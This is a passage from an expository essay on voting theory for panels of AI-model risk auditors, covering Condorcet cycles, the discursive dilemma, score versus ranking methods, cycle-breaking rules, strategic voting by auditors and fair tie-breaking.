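| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each auditor is consistent, the panel contradicts itself by finding that the model can do serious harm and that its safeguards can be bypassed, and then concluding that the risk is acceptable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit illustrate it with three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable.

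This can happen fairly easily in a small panel. If each auditor is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the first two statements, three auditors contradict themselves as a group in 6 of 64 cases, or 9.4%, and five auditors do so in 14.6%. Like the earlier figures for random rankings, these are benchmarks, not forecasts.

Methods other than majority voting also have this problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, treats all members equally, decides each statement only from the votes on that statement, and uses the same test for every statement.

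### The link to Condorcet's paradox

A ranking is also a set of linked yes-or-no judgments. An auditor with the ranking ABC accepts the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C". In the smallest cycle, a majority accepts the first two statements and rejects the third, although every auditor agrees that the first two imply the third. List and Pettit therefore treat Condorcet's paradox as a version of the discursive dilemma.

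As in a cycle of three options, the majorities can average at most two-thirds of the panel, because a consistent auditor can hold at most two of the panel's three contradictory views.

Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker arrive at the link differently. They show that when people vote on several questions separately, the winning combination of answers may be one that nobody chose. In 1990, for instance, none of the roughly 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County was on the winning side of all 28 ballot propositions.

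To turn a cycle into a case of this kind, they ask three questions in a circle: is *a* better than *b*, is *b* better than *c*, and is *c* better than *a*? Someone with a consistent ranking cannot answer yes to all three or no to all three. But when they apply these questions to Riker's reconstruction of the House of Representatives in 1846, the majority answers no every time, by 93 to 79, 107 to 65 and 129½ to 42½. (The half votes come from splitting a group of three members equally between two possible rankings.)

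The reverse does not always hold. With four or more options, the majority's answers can form a consistent ranking that no auditor holds. In one of their examples, three voters rank the options *bacd*, *cabd* and *dabc*. The majority ranking is *abcd*, so *a* is the Condorcet winner even though no voter ranks it first.

### Vote on the premises or on the conclusion?

A panel can avoid the contradiction by voting on only some of the statements. If it votes on the premises (the first two columns of the table) and deduces the conclusion, it finds the risk unacceptable. If it votes only on the conclusion, it finds the risk acceptable by 2 to 1. Because the verdict depends on the method, the panel should choose the method before anyone knows the votes.

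*Democracy and Argument* (Rabinowicz and Bovens, 2004) uses the jury theorem to compare voting on the premises with voting on the conclusion. Voting on the premises is clearly better if the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons. It is usually better even if only the final answer matters, though voting on the conclusion is then sometimes more reliable.

For example, suppose three auditors each judge any given premise correctly 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent.

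| True state of the model | Finds risk unacceptable, voting on premises | Finds risk unacceptable, voting on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one premise true | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Neither premise true | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Voting on the premises catches more of the unacceptable risks but also raises more false alarms. A majority that accepts the conclusion must also accept both premises, but each premise can win a majority from different people even when no majority accepts the conclusion.

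The effect reverses if the panel's standard sets out when to clear a model. Suppose a model is fit for release only if it has no dangerous abilities *and* its safeguards hold. If one of three auditors accepts both premises and the other two each accept a different one, voting on the premises clears the model, although two of the three auditors would reject it. Which method is more cautious therefore depends on how the standard is written.

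Voting on premises also gives auditors a reason to misreport their findings. Auditor 2 thinks the risk is acceptable because the safeguards hold. If Auditor 2 falsely denied that the model can do serious harm, the first premise would fail by 2 to 1 and Auditor 2 would get their preferred verdict. Requiring evidence for each answer would make misreporting harder.

The auditors could instead rank all four combinations of answers to the premises and vote on those as packages, but this doesn't reliably remove the problem. In one of List and Pettit's examples, the package vote produces a Condorcet winner even though separate votes on the statements contradict one another. In another, the separate votes are consistent but the packages form a cycle.

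### Questions that are steps on one scale

Majority answers to some linked questions cannot contradict each other. Suppose the panel asks whether a risk is at least moderate, then at least serious, then at least severe. Anyone who answers yes to a later question must also answer yes to the earlier ones, so the number of yes votes can only stay the same or fall. With an odd number of auditors, the highest level that wins a majority is the median of their individual ratings.

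List proved a more general result that resembles Black's theorem on single-peaked rankings. If an odd number of auditors can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other, the majority's answers are consistent, because they are the answers of the auditor in the middle. The three auditors in the first table cannot form such a line, because each would have to stand at an end.

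### What scores add, and what they cost

With scores, each auditor gives every option a number, and the panel compares the options' means or medians. If A's mean is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. *Condorcet cycles*, by Kok, Shentrup and Smith, presents this as a reason to prefer scores to rankings. The page is on a website that promotes score voting.

The drawback is that the panel may overrule a majority. In an example from Balinski and Laraki, which Kok and colleagues give in numbers, five auditors score two options, and higher scores are better:

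| Option | Auditor 1 | Auditor 2 | Auditor 3 | Auditor 4 | Auditor 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The first three auditors prefer A, so A wins a majority vote. But sorted from best to worst, B's scores are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and A's are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, so B is ahead at every position. Balinski and Laraki say B's grades dominate A's, and they consider it clearly unacceptable for a voting method to choose A.

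Their argument is persuasive if a 4 means the same thing to every auditor. In that case, three auditors see A as slightly better, while two see B as much better. De Swart, in *How to Choose a President, Mayor, Chair*, adds that the majority depends on which auditor gave which score. The same two lists of scores could come from five auditors who each prefer B by one point.

But a panel that uses scores can overrule a much larger majority. Suppose the five auditors score A at 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0 and, in the same order, score B at 4, 3, 1, 0 and 5. Four of the five prefer A, but B has the higher mean (2.6 to 2.4) and the higher median (3 to 2). If the fifth auditor has misunderstood the scale, the panel has overruled four people because of one person's mistake.

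The two approaches also disagreed on the results from a real panel of about the same size as an audit team. In 2015 a six-member jury at a Paris university graded six students who wanted doctoral fellowships. Student A came first by every method. Three jurors graded C above B, two graded B above C, and one graded them equally, so pairwise majority put C second. B and C both had a median grade of Very Good. Balinski and Laraki's method, majority judgment, compares medians and breaks ties using the grades on either side. It put B second because B's grades were closer together.

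### When the scores tie

Scores remove the cycle but do not always produce a winner. The three specialists who weighted the hazards differently gave the options these scores:

| Option | Biology | Cyber | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: filter | 45 | 35 | 40 |
| B: limit access | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| C: retrain | 35 | 40 | 45 |

All three options have the same set of scores, so they tie on mean (40), median (40) and majority judgment. The panel has a three-way tie instead of a cycle and still has to choose.

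Medians are especially likely to tie when the scale has few levels. If five auditors scored two options at random from 0 to 5, the medians would tie 23% of the time. In the German surveys, which used an 11-point scale, Song found that both politicians had the same median in 13,809 pairs, or 25%.

Song therefore uses a finer median that also reflects how many scores lie above and below the ordinary one. For the scores 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7, the ordinary median is 3. The halfway point of the seven scores is three-quarters of the way through the block of 3s, so if that block covers the range from 2.5 to 3.5, the finer median is 3.25.

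### Unequal scales and exaggeration

A mean makes sense only if each step on the scale is worth the same. Balinski and Laraki doubt that this is usually true. In diving, for instance, a rise from 9 to 9½ is much rarer and harder to achieve than a rise from 4½ to 5.

Severity scores have a serious problem because the panel's priority can depend on the numbers assigned to the severity levels. Suppose three auditors all rate one hazard as moderate, and rate another as none, minor and catastrophic respectively. If the levels from none to catastrophic count as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first hazard has the higher mean, 2 to 1.67. If catastrophic counts as 10 instead, the second has the higher mean, 3.67 to 2, even though no auditor has changed their mind.

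The median avoids this because it uses only the order of the levels. The first hazard's median is moderate and the second's is minor, whatever number stands for catastrophic. But the median also ignores how serious the lone warning is. If one auditor has found something the others missed, a panel that relies on the median may never discuss it.

Auditors can also use the same scale differently. If one gives scores from 0 to 5 and another stays between 2 and 3, the first will have more influence on the means. Defining each level in advance, for example by how many people could be hurt, is better than stretching everyone's scores to run from 0 to 5. Stretching would make each score depend on which other options were on the list.

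Auditors could also exaggerate their scores to change the result. In the three-way tie, the biology specialist could make the filter win on means by raising the filter's score from 45 to 46. This would not change the filter's median because, as de Swart explains, an auditor whose score is already above the median cannot raise the median by giving a higher score.

This protection is only partial. The biology specialist's 40 is itself the median score for limiting access. Lowering it to 0 would cut that option's median to 35 and leave the other two options tied. Balinski and Laraki's evidence from sport still favours the median. In a figure-skating competition they analysed, adding up the scores would have let each of the nine judges obtain exactly their preferred order by changing their own scores. Majority judgment drastically reduced the opportunities for such manipulation.

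Scores offer little benefit if every auditor exaggerates. Suppose all five auditors in the first example give their preferred option 5 and the other 0. A then wins on means (3 to 2) and on medians (5 to 0), as it would in a majority vote.

### Fitted ratings can conceal a cycle

Some methods calculate scores from pairwise votes instead of asking for them. The best known is the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers use for rankings of chatbots, among other things. It gives each option *i* a positive strength *s*ᵢ and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring *i* to *j* is

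*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit the votes. Since each option gets one number, the resulting order is always transitive, even when the majorities are not.

In the smallest cycle, each option wins three of its six individual comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same strength. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the votes were all 2 to 1. A panel that split evenly on every pair would produce the same ratings.

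With Felsenthal's 11 auditors, the ratings look more decisive. When every auditor compares every pair, the model ranks the options by their total votes, which are 18 for filtering, 17 for limiting access, 16 for retraining and 15 for further testing. It predicts that about 52% of auditors would prefer filtering to limiting access, but only 4 of the 11 (36%) do. The published ranking would put filtering first without showing that a majority of 7 to 4 prefers limiting access.

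The cycle is still in the data, and anyone can find it by comparing the predictions with the actual votes for each pair. A panel that uses fitted ratings should therefore publish both the predictions and the votes. Agreement between several methods is only partly reassuring. When Chang and colleagues used the three metrics they considered informative enough, Bradley–Terry and two voting rules ranked the four AI models in the same order, but the methods disagreed about the closest pair once two weaker metrics were added.

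### How often would medians overrule a majority?

In large groups, very seldom. It happened in only 213 of 41,512 pairs in the German surveys, or 0.5%, and Song's breakdown shows how quickly the conflict disappears as the gap between the medians widens:

| Gap between the medians | Pairs | Lower median won the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 297 | 22 (7.4%) |
| 1 | 22,195 | 191 (0.9%) |
| 1.5 or more | 19,020 | 0 |

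These rates may be too low for a panel of five, where one person can move the median by several points. A panel can check for itself without collecting more data, because the scores also show which option each auditor prefers in every pair. If the majority and the medians give different results, the auditors can look at the individual scores and ask whether the minority has stronger evidence or just uses the scale differently.

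### A working rule from bank regulation

Bank regulators already combine conflicting verdicts about a single item. Banks must hold capital against their loans and other assets, and each asset's risk weight helps determine how much. Some countries let banks base these weights on ratings from credit rating agencies. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* contains rules for cases where the agencies disagree.

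If a bank has two ratings with different risk weights, "the higher risk weight will be applied". If it has three or more, it looks at "the two ratings that correspond to the lowest risk weights". If those two differ, it again uses the higher one. In both cases, the bank ends up with the second-lowest weight:

| Risk weights from the ratings | Weight the bank uses |
|---|---|
| 50%, 100% | 100% |
| 20%, 50%, 100% | 50% |
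| 20%, 50%, 100%, 100%, 150% | 50% |

With two ratings, the rule uses the stricter one. With three, it uses the median. With five, it is more lenient than the median, because three agencies can assign a higher weight than the one it uses. An AI panel that copied the rule to be cautious would therefore become less cautious as it grew.

The rule also gives a bank with two ratings an incentive to collect more, because another rating can lower the weight but never raise it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision forbids banks to "cherry-pick" ratings or switch agencies arbitrarily, and requires them to use their chosen agencies consistently. An AI company that could hire a third auditor after seeing two unfavourable reports would have the same incentive, so a similar ban would make sense.

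Basel also lets agencies use different scales, because national supervisors decide which risk weight each agency's grades correspond to. They consider, among other things, how the agency defines default. A regulator could similarly translate each AI auditor's findings into shared levels of response, such as restricting, suspending or withdrawing a model.

Such a rule works only for options that have an agreed order of strictness. Suspending a model is stricter than restricting it, but if one auditor wants a filter and another wants retraining, the panel must first agree which is stricter.

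## Which option do the standard cycle-breaking rules choose?

For the panel of 11 auditors, each of the four options can win under at least one of the standard cycle-breaking rules. Filtering dangerous requests (A) beats retraining the model (C) by 8 to 3, retraining beats limiting access (B) by 7 to 4, and limiting access beats filtering by 7 to 4. Further testing (D) loses to each of the others by 6 to 5.

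| Rule | What it selects when there is no Condorcet winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | The option whose worst defeat is smallest | D |
| Black | The option with the highest Borda score | A |
| Ranked pairs | The top of an order built from the largest majorities | A and B level |
| Schulze | The option with the strongest chains of majorities | A and B level |
| Kemeny | The top of the order that matches the most individual judgments | A and B level |
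| Condorcet-Hare | The survivor after repeatedly dropping the option with the fewest first places | A or C |

All six rules select the Condorcet winner if there is one, so they can choose differently only when there is none. According to *The Marquis de Condorcet*, a page on Andrew Myers's online voting service CIVS, the choice of rule rarely matters when picking a single winner. That is reassuring for ordinary elections, but not for a panel that already has a cycle.

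### Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze

Minimax chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. A's worst defeat is by 3 votes (against B), B's is by 3 (against C), C's is by 5 (against A) and D's is by 1, so D wins. The number of defeats doesn't matter, so an option that loses every comparison can still come first.

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, builds a complete order:

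1. List the pairwise results from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Accept each result in turn, but skip any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
3. Select the option at the top of the order that the accepted results form.

The panel first accepts A over C, which has a margin of 5. C over B and B over A both have a margin of 3, and the panel can accept only one of them. Accepting C over B gives the order ACB, and accepting B over A gives BAC. The three narrow results against D then put D last. The panel therefore needs a tie-break between the two equal margins to choose between A and B.

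The Schulze rule also lets one option beat another indirectly, through a chain of majorities, and a chain is only as strong as its smallest majority. B beats A directly with 7 votes, but A beats C with 8 and C beats B with 7, so A has a chain of strength 7 to B, and the two are level. A is ahead of C, because its direct win has a strength of 8 and C's best chain back to A, through B, has only 7. B and C are level at 7. D beats no other option, so it has no chain to any of them. Only A and B have no option ahead of them.

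### Kemeny, Borda and Black

The Kemeny rule scores each of the 24 possible orders of the four options by counting how many of the auditors' individual judgments agree with it. Eleven auditors each compare six pairs, which makes 66 judgments. ACBD and BACD each agree with 37, more than any other order, so A and B tie again. CBAD agrees with 35 and ABCD with 34.

A Borda score gives an option 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third. A scores 18, B 17, C 16 and D 15. Duncan Black's rule uses these scores only when there is no Condorcet winner, and here it selects A.

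Nanson's rule uses the same scores but selects B. It drops every option that scores at or below the average of 16.5, then scores the rest again. This removes C and D, and B beats A by 7 to 4.

### Condorcet-Hare

The Hare rule, also known as instant-runoff voting, repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places and passes those votes to each auditor's next choice. Condorcet-Hare applies it when there is no Condorcet winner. D starts with five first places, C with three, A with two and B with one:

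1. B drops out, and its one vote passes to A. A and C now have three each, and D has five.
2. A and C tie for last place. If C drops out, its votes pass to A, which beats D by 6 to 5. If A drops out, its votes pass to C, which beats D by 6 to 5.

The name covers several procedures. Green-Armytage, in *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, describes four that nearly always agree. On this profile they don't:

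- Woodall's version selects the member of the top cycle that lasts longest in the Hare count. That is A or C, as in the basic rule.
- Benham's version stops as soon as one remaining option beats all the others. Once B has gone, A beats both C and D, so A wins without a tie.
- Smith-AV starts by removing everything outside the top cycle, in this case D. A and B then have four first places each and C has three. C drops out, and B beats A by 7 to 4.
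- Tideman's version also removes everything outside the top cycle, but does so again after each elimination. It selects B too.

A panel that adopts "Condorcet-Hare" without specifying the version has therefore not yet chosen a rule.

### Why minimax differs from the others

Minimax disagrees with ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny here only because further testing (D) is one of the options. If we remove D from every ranking, minimax also ties A and B, since each has a worst defeat of 3 votes. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) points out that the four rules always agree when there are only three options.

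The other three rules always select from the top cycle, which does not include D. Black's rule can select an option outside the top cycle, but it never selects a Condorcet loser. A Condorcet loser wins fewer than half the votes in each of its comparisons, so its Borda score is below average.

### Is further testing really the closest to everyone?

Felsenthal objects to minimax because it can select an option that loses to every other. Darlington replies with a three-dimensional spatial model of the same 11 voters, in which D is easily the best choice. Five voters are very close to D. The other six are far from D, but most of them are nearly as far from another option. For example, the three who rank the options CBAD are about 73.9 units from both A and D.

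| Option | Average distance from the 11 voters |
|---|---|
| A | 80.6 |
| B | 81.7 |
| C | 77.9 |
| D | 42.3 |

This example shows that a Condorcet loser isn't always a bad choice. It doesn't show that D is a good choice for these auditors, because rankings don't include distances and the same 11 rankings fit very different positions. Suppose A, B and C are the corners of a small flat triangle, each one unit from its centre, and D is ten units above the centre. D's five supporters are halfway between the triangle and D, its six opponents are in the triangle, and each auditor is slightly off centre to preserve their order of A, B and C. All 11 rankings are unchanged, but D is now 7.7 units from the auditors on average, compared with about 2.9 for each of the others.

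The panel would need to ask how strongly the auditors object to D. If the six see D as only slightly worse than their third choice, Darlington's picture fits better. If they think leaving the model in service would put people in danger, the second picture fits better, and Felsenthal's objection is much stronger.

### What Darlington's simulations measured

Darlington also tested whether each rule's choice would become the Condorcet winner if opinions shifted slightly. Each simulated election had 75 voters and 10 candidates, placed at random on a plane and most densely in the middle. Darlington kept only the elections without a Condorcet winner, recorded each rule's choice, and then moved every voter a tiny distance in a random direction. If there was still no Condorcet winner, Darlington moved the voters again, up to five times. About two-thirds of the elections never produced one, and Darlington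 left those out.

In the 100,000 that did, minimax had picked the later Condorcet winner 73,017 times, Schulze 67,965 times and Black's rule 47,901 times. Hare, which is the same as basic Condorcet-Hare when there is no Condorcet winner, had picked it 27,507 times.

Minimax's lead over Schulze is partly due to ties. Schulze left candidates tied in 10,157 elections, which Darlington counted as failures, while minimax had a tie-breaker. In another comparison over three million elections, Darlington ignored those where Schulze produced a tie. Minimax then did better in 743 elections and Schulze in 633, a much smaller lead.

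The test also favours minimax by design, because minimax chooses the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and small random movements are most likely to reverse small defeats. In a different test with 100 voters, Darlington gave credit to the rule that chose the candidate nearer the centre of the voters. Minimax did better than Black's rule in 317 of 100,000 elections and worse in 252.

One of Darlington's simulations included groups nearer the size of an audit panel. It compared minimax with Condorcet-Hare for 15, 35, 75 and 155 voters, with between 3 and 15 candidates. For each combination, Darlington collected 1,000 elections in which the two rules chose different winners. Minimax chose the more central candidate in 561 to 876 of the 1,000, depending on the combination.

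Choosing the most central candidate makes sense for a mayor, who has to represent people with conflicting wishes, and choosing the most central option makes sense when auditors differ only in how strict they are. But filtering is not a compromise between limiting access and retraining, and the option in the middle of the auditors' opinions may not best protect the public.

### When auditors are trying to find one right answer

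The mathematician and economist Peyton Young defended the Kemeny rule on different grounds in 1988, developing an argument of Condorcet's. Suppose the options have a true order, and each auditor judges each pair correctly with the same probability *p*, which is above one-half, with all errors independent. If an order agrees with *k* of the 66 judgments, the probability of seeing those judgments when that order is true is proportional to

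*p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(66 − *k*).

Because *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, this is largest when *k* is largest. The Kemeny order is therefore the likeliest true order.

Even if Young's assumptions hold, this profile gives only weak evidence about which order is true or which option is best. The two best orders agree with 37 of the 66 judgments, or 56%. If *p* is also 56%, DACB, which agrees with 34, is still about half as likely to be true as either of them. If every order was equally likely beforehand, adding up the probabilities of the orders that start with each option gives A a 33% chance of being best, B 29%, C 21% and D 17%.

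The assumptions are reasonable when auditors are estimating the same thing from separate evidence. For instance, they might test four filters independently and then rank them by how many dangerous requests each would let through. Darlington similarly says that the Kemeny and Borda rules were designed for voters with shared goals.

The assumptions fail when the auditors want different things, because there is then no single true order to recover. They also fail when auditors share data or methods. The rankings in the 11-auditor panel suggest a real division, because independent mistakes about one true order would normally put D in the middle of at least a few rankings, and all 11 auditors put D first or last. If they had ranked the options at random, the chance of all 11 doing so would be 1 in 2,048.

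### Black's rule in small groups

Two studies from 2014 favour Black's rule for small groups. In the first, Plassmann and Tideman used their calibrated spatial model to count voting anomalies, including ties and several paradoxes, such as one voter getting a better result by not voting. Unlike Felsenthal, they argue that a serious flaw matters little if it rarely occurs.

They simulated a million three-candidate elections for each size of electorate. With three candidates, their results for the Kemeny rule also apply to minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze:

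| What happened | Black, 10 voters | Kemeny, 10 voters | Black, 11 voters | Kemeny, 11 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tie | 6.48% | 20.81% | 0.85% | 2.27% |
| One voter could gain by naming only a first choice | 5.42% | 0.11% | 3.26% | 0.89% |
| At least one anomaly of any kind | 24.60% | 24.60% | 6.00% | 2.79% |

Black's rule produces far fewer ties when the number of voters is even. Two candidates who tie head-to-head usually do differently against the third, so their Borda scores differ. Plassmann and Tideman consider this reduction in ties more important than the extra opportunities for strategic voting, because everyone notices a tie, while voters may never notice that they could have gained by hiding part of their ranking. They conclude that Black's rule and Nanson's rule are the most attractive of the 14 they tested.

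An odd-sized panel has less reason to follow that advice. With 11 voters, Black's rule still produces fewer ties, but by less than 1.5 percentage points, and it produces anomalies in more than twice as many elections. The panel could also remove the most common problem by requiring complete rankings, since nobody could then gain by submitting only a first choice.

In the second study, *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the “best” candidate?*, Tideman and Plassmann (2014) simulated elections in which they could define the best candidate in advance, and measured how often each of 14 rules chose that candidate. Black's rule tended to do so most often, especially with few voters. This result is relevant to auditors looking for one right answer, but a panel can't use it to decide which harms matter most.

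Neither study settles what a panel with four options should do. Plassmann and Tideman say that the rules need further testing with four or more candidates, and the dispute over D can arise only with at least four.

### Ranking a rival last

A panel must also consider whether auditors could get a better result by submitting false rankings. One common method is burying, which means ranking a strong rival lower than one honestly would. When auditors already know one another's opinions, burying can create a cycle that their honest rankings would not produce.

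Suppose a different panel of 11 auditors is choosing among filtering (A), limiting access (B) and retraining (C):

| Auditors | Honest ranking | Submitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ABC | ABC |
| 5 | BAC | BCA |
| 2 | CAB | CAB |

With honest rankings, A beats B 6 to 5 and C 9 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. The five auditors who favour B then pretend to prefer C to A. C now beats A 7 to 4, while A still beats B 6 to 5 and B still beats C 9 to 2. Minimax selects B because B has the smallest worst defeat. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny also select B. Black's rule does too, because B's Borda score is 14, compared with 10 for A and 9 for C.

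Condorcet-Hare still selects A. C is eliminated with only two first-place votes, those votes pass to A, and A beats B by 6 to 5. The Hare count uses only each auditor's highest remaining choice, so swapping A and C below B has no effect while B remains.

The number of auditors needed for the trick also depends on the rule. Under minimax all five must take part, because four would only tie A with B. Four are enough under Black's rule, and two would be enough if the panel used Borda scores from the start.

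Burying can also backfire, as Darlington stresses. If the four auditors who favour A respond by ranking B last, C beats A by 7 to 4 and B by 6 to 5. C becomes the Condorcet winner, although nine of the 11 auditors honestly rank it last. All six rules, including Condorcet-Hare, would then select C.

Tideman prefers Condorcet-Hare largely because it is hard to manipulate. Green-Armytage and colleagues tested this with 126,637 three-candidate contests drawn from German surveys. They counted a contest as resistant if no group of voters could change their votes and elect someone they all preferred to the honest winner. They also checked whether honest voting elected the candidate with the highest total of voters' ratings:

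| Rule | Resistant to strategy | Elected the highest-rated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet-Hare | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Minimax | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| Black | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| Borda | 62.3% | 95.4% |

The rules differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation, but they give almost equally good results when votes are honest, mainly because almost every contest had a Condorcet winner. The figures for minimax again also apply to ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny.

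The typical survey had about 1,000 respondents, but Green-Armytage also simulated elections in which nine voters ranked three options at random. A group of these voters could manipulate each of the four Condorcet-Hare versions in about 10% of cases, compared with 36% for minimax and 34% for Schulze and ranked pairs. These are minimum estimates, because every member of the group had to submit the same false ranking.

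Darlington thinks the danger under minimax is small in public elections, because the plotters would need to know fairly accurately how everyone else would vote, and newspapers would report a plot involving hundreds of people. Neither protection applies to a panel of auditors. Its members may know one another's views after a week of meetings, and five of them can agree on a plot in private.

Even Condorcet-Hare is vulnerable to strategic voting, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no reasonable rule based on rankings can prevent it in every case when there are three or more options. In the original 11-auditor panel, two of the three auditors who rank the options CBAD could falsely rank B first. B would then beat C by 6 to 5 and also beat A and D, so every rule in the first table would select it. This strategy, called compromising, would benefit the two auditors if the panel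 would otherwise have chosen A or D, because they prefer B to both.

### Adding near-duplicate options

Whoever draws up the list of options can also influence the result without anyone submitting a false ranking. Suppose someone adds B′ to the original four options. B′ limits access to vetted users, as B does, but has a longer application form. All 11 auditors rank it immediately below B.

| Rule | Original list | After adding B′ |
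|---|---|---|
| Minimax | D | D |
| Black | A | B |
| Ranked pairs | A and B level | A and B level |
| Schulze | A and B level | A and B level |
| Kemeny | A and B level | C |
| Condorcet-Hare | A or C | A or C |

Black's rule switches from filtering to limiting access because B gains 11 points from its duplicate, while A gains only 4. The Borda scores are now 28 for B, 23 for C, 22 for A, 20 for D and 17 for B′. Darlington describes how a political party could exploit the same weakness by encouraging less popular candidates with similar views to run.

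The effect on Kemeny is stranger, because a duplicate of B makes C win. Any order of A, B and C must overrule at least one majority in the cycle, and Kemeny chooses the order that overrules the smallest total margin. Before the duplicate was added, the smallest margins in the cycle were C over B and B over A, at 3 each. Each of these majorities now has a twin involving B′, so overruling it and its twin adds 6 to the total. Overruling A over C still adds only 5, so Kemeny chooses the order CBB′AD.

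Ranked pairs and Schulze resist this tactic in general. Under either rule, replacing one option with near-duplicates that everyone ranks side by side can change which of them wins, but not whether one of them wins. In the Hare count, B′ has no first places, so it is eliminated immediately without affecting the result.

Minimax resists B′ but not every set of duplicates. Suppose someone who opposes further testing replaces D with three slightly different testing plans. Four auditors rank the plans D1, D2, D3, another four rank them D2, D3, D1, and three rank them D3, D1, D2. The plans form their own cycle, in which D1 and D2 each lose to another plan by 3 votes and D3 loses by 5. Every testing plan now has a worst defeat of at least 3 votes, whereas D's was only 1. Minimax therefore ties A, B, D1 and D2, even though nobody has changed their mind about testing.

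Basic Condorcet-Hare has a similar weakness. If someone replaces a Condorcet winner with three duplicates that beat one another in a circle, no Condorcet winner remains, and the Hare count may select an option other than the duplicates. The versions that choose only from the top cycle avoid this because that cycle contains only the three duplicates.

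## What should decide when the rules tie or disagree?

A panel can settle disagreements between cycle-breaking rules by adopting one rule before anyone knows the rankings. Otherwise, the chair of the 11-auditor panel could justify any of the four options by naming a suitable rule. The chosen rule may still produce a tie, so the panel also needs a final tie-break. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, prove that minimax, Kemeny and Borda can all produce ties in a panel of any size when there are three or more options.

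### Why some ties have no fair solution

In the smallest cycle, three auditors submit the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. If we rename A to B, B to C and C to A, the first ranking becomes BCA, the second CAB and the third ABC. The panel still has the same three rankings, but each now comes from a different auditor.

An anonymous rule must choose the same option as before, because the rankings are the same. A neutral rule must follow the renaming, so if it chose A before, it must now choose B. A rule that picks a single option here can't do both, so it favours either an auditor or an option.

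*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves a general version of this result that also covers sports leagues and chess tournaments. When the available information does not distinguish the tied options, one can either leave the tie or break it with something external, such as a coin toss or alphabetical order.

### Which panel sizes avoid the problem?

The French economist Hervé Moulin worked out in 1983 when a fair and decisive rule exists. Bubboloni and Gori give his condition for a rule with four properties: it is anonymous, it is neutral, it always picks exactly one option, and it never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other option. For *n* auditors and *m* options, such a rule exists only if

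gcd(*n*, *m*!) = 1,

where gcd is the greatest common divisor and *m*! is 1 × 2 × … × *m*. In other words, no whole number from 2 up to the number of options may divide the size of the panel.

| Options | Panels of 3 to 15 that pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 |
| 3 or 4 | 5, 7, 11, 13 |
| 5 or 6 | 7, 11, 13 |

With four options, panels of 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 fail. With nine auditors, for example, suppose three rank the options ABCD, three BCAD and three CABD. Renaming A to B, B to C and C to A gives the same set of rankings, so a fair rule cannot pick A, B or C over the other two. It cannot pick D either, because everyone ranks D last. The same construction works whenever the panel size is divisible by a prime no larger than the number of options.

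The condition is also sufficient. Suppose a renaming that moves some options leaves the profile unchanged. Repeating it a suitable number of times gives a renaming that returns to the start after *p* steps, for some prime *p* no larger than *m*. Each step turns every ranking into a different one, so the rankings fall into sets of *p*, with equally many auditors behind each ranking in a set. The panel size *n* is therefore a multiple of *p*. If no such *p* divides *n*, every option has a distinct place in the profile, and a rule can use the differences to choose.

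*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* shows that without the requirement about options that everyone ranks below another, a rule exists unless the number of options is a sum of divisors of *n* that are each greater than 1. A rule therefore exists for three auditors and four options, because 4 is not a sum of threes. But if the auditors submit ABCD, BCAD and CABD, then A, B and C are in symmetric positions, and the rule would have to choose D, which all three auditors rank last.

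A panel that passes Moulin's test may still have several fair tie-breaks to choose from. In the 11-auditor panel, ranked pairs produced a tie between filtering and limiting access. Borda scores would break the tie in favour of filtering, by 18 to 17, while a direct comparison would favour limiting access, by 7 to 4. Both methods treat all auditors and all options alike, so the panel has to pick one in advance.

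Some ties can still be broken fairly when a panel fails the test. With three auditors and three options, every cycle has the symmetry that defeats a fair rule. With nine auditors and random rankings, 7.8% of profiles contain a cycle but only 0.9% have that symmetry, so about seven in eight cycles contain some difference that a fair tie-break could use. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) proposes a tie-breaking method that stays anonymous and neutral wherever possible.

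### What can a panel give up?

| Final tie-break | What the panel gives up | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | A reason for choosing this option over the others | Whoever adopted the lottery |
| Chair's casting vote | Equal treatment of auditors | The chair |
| Regulator's decision | Control over the result | The regulator |
| Fixed order of options | Equal treatment of options | Whoever wrote the order |
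| More testing and a second vote | A prompt decision | Whoever controls the model in the meantime |
| Publishing the cycle | A single verdict | Whoever acts on the report |

### Drawing lots

In the smallest cycle, a lottery that gives each option a one-third chance treats all auditors and options alike until the draw. When the majorities differ in size, a panel can use a maximal lottery, which Fishburn proposed in 1984. It assigns a probability *p* to each option so that, for every option X,

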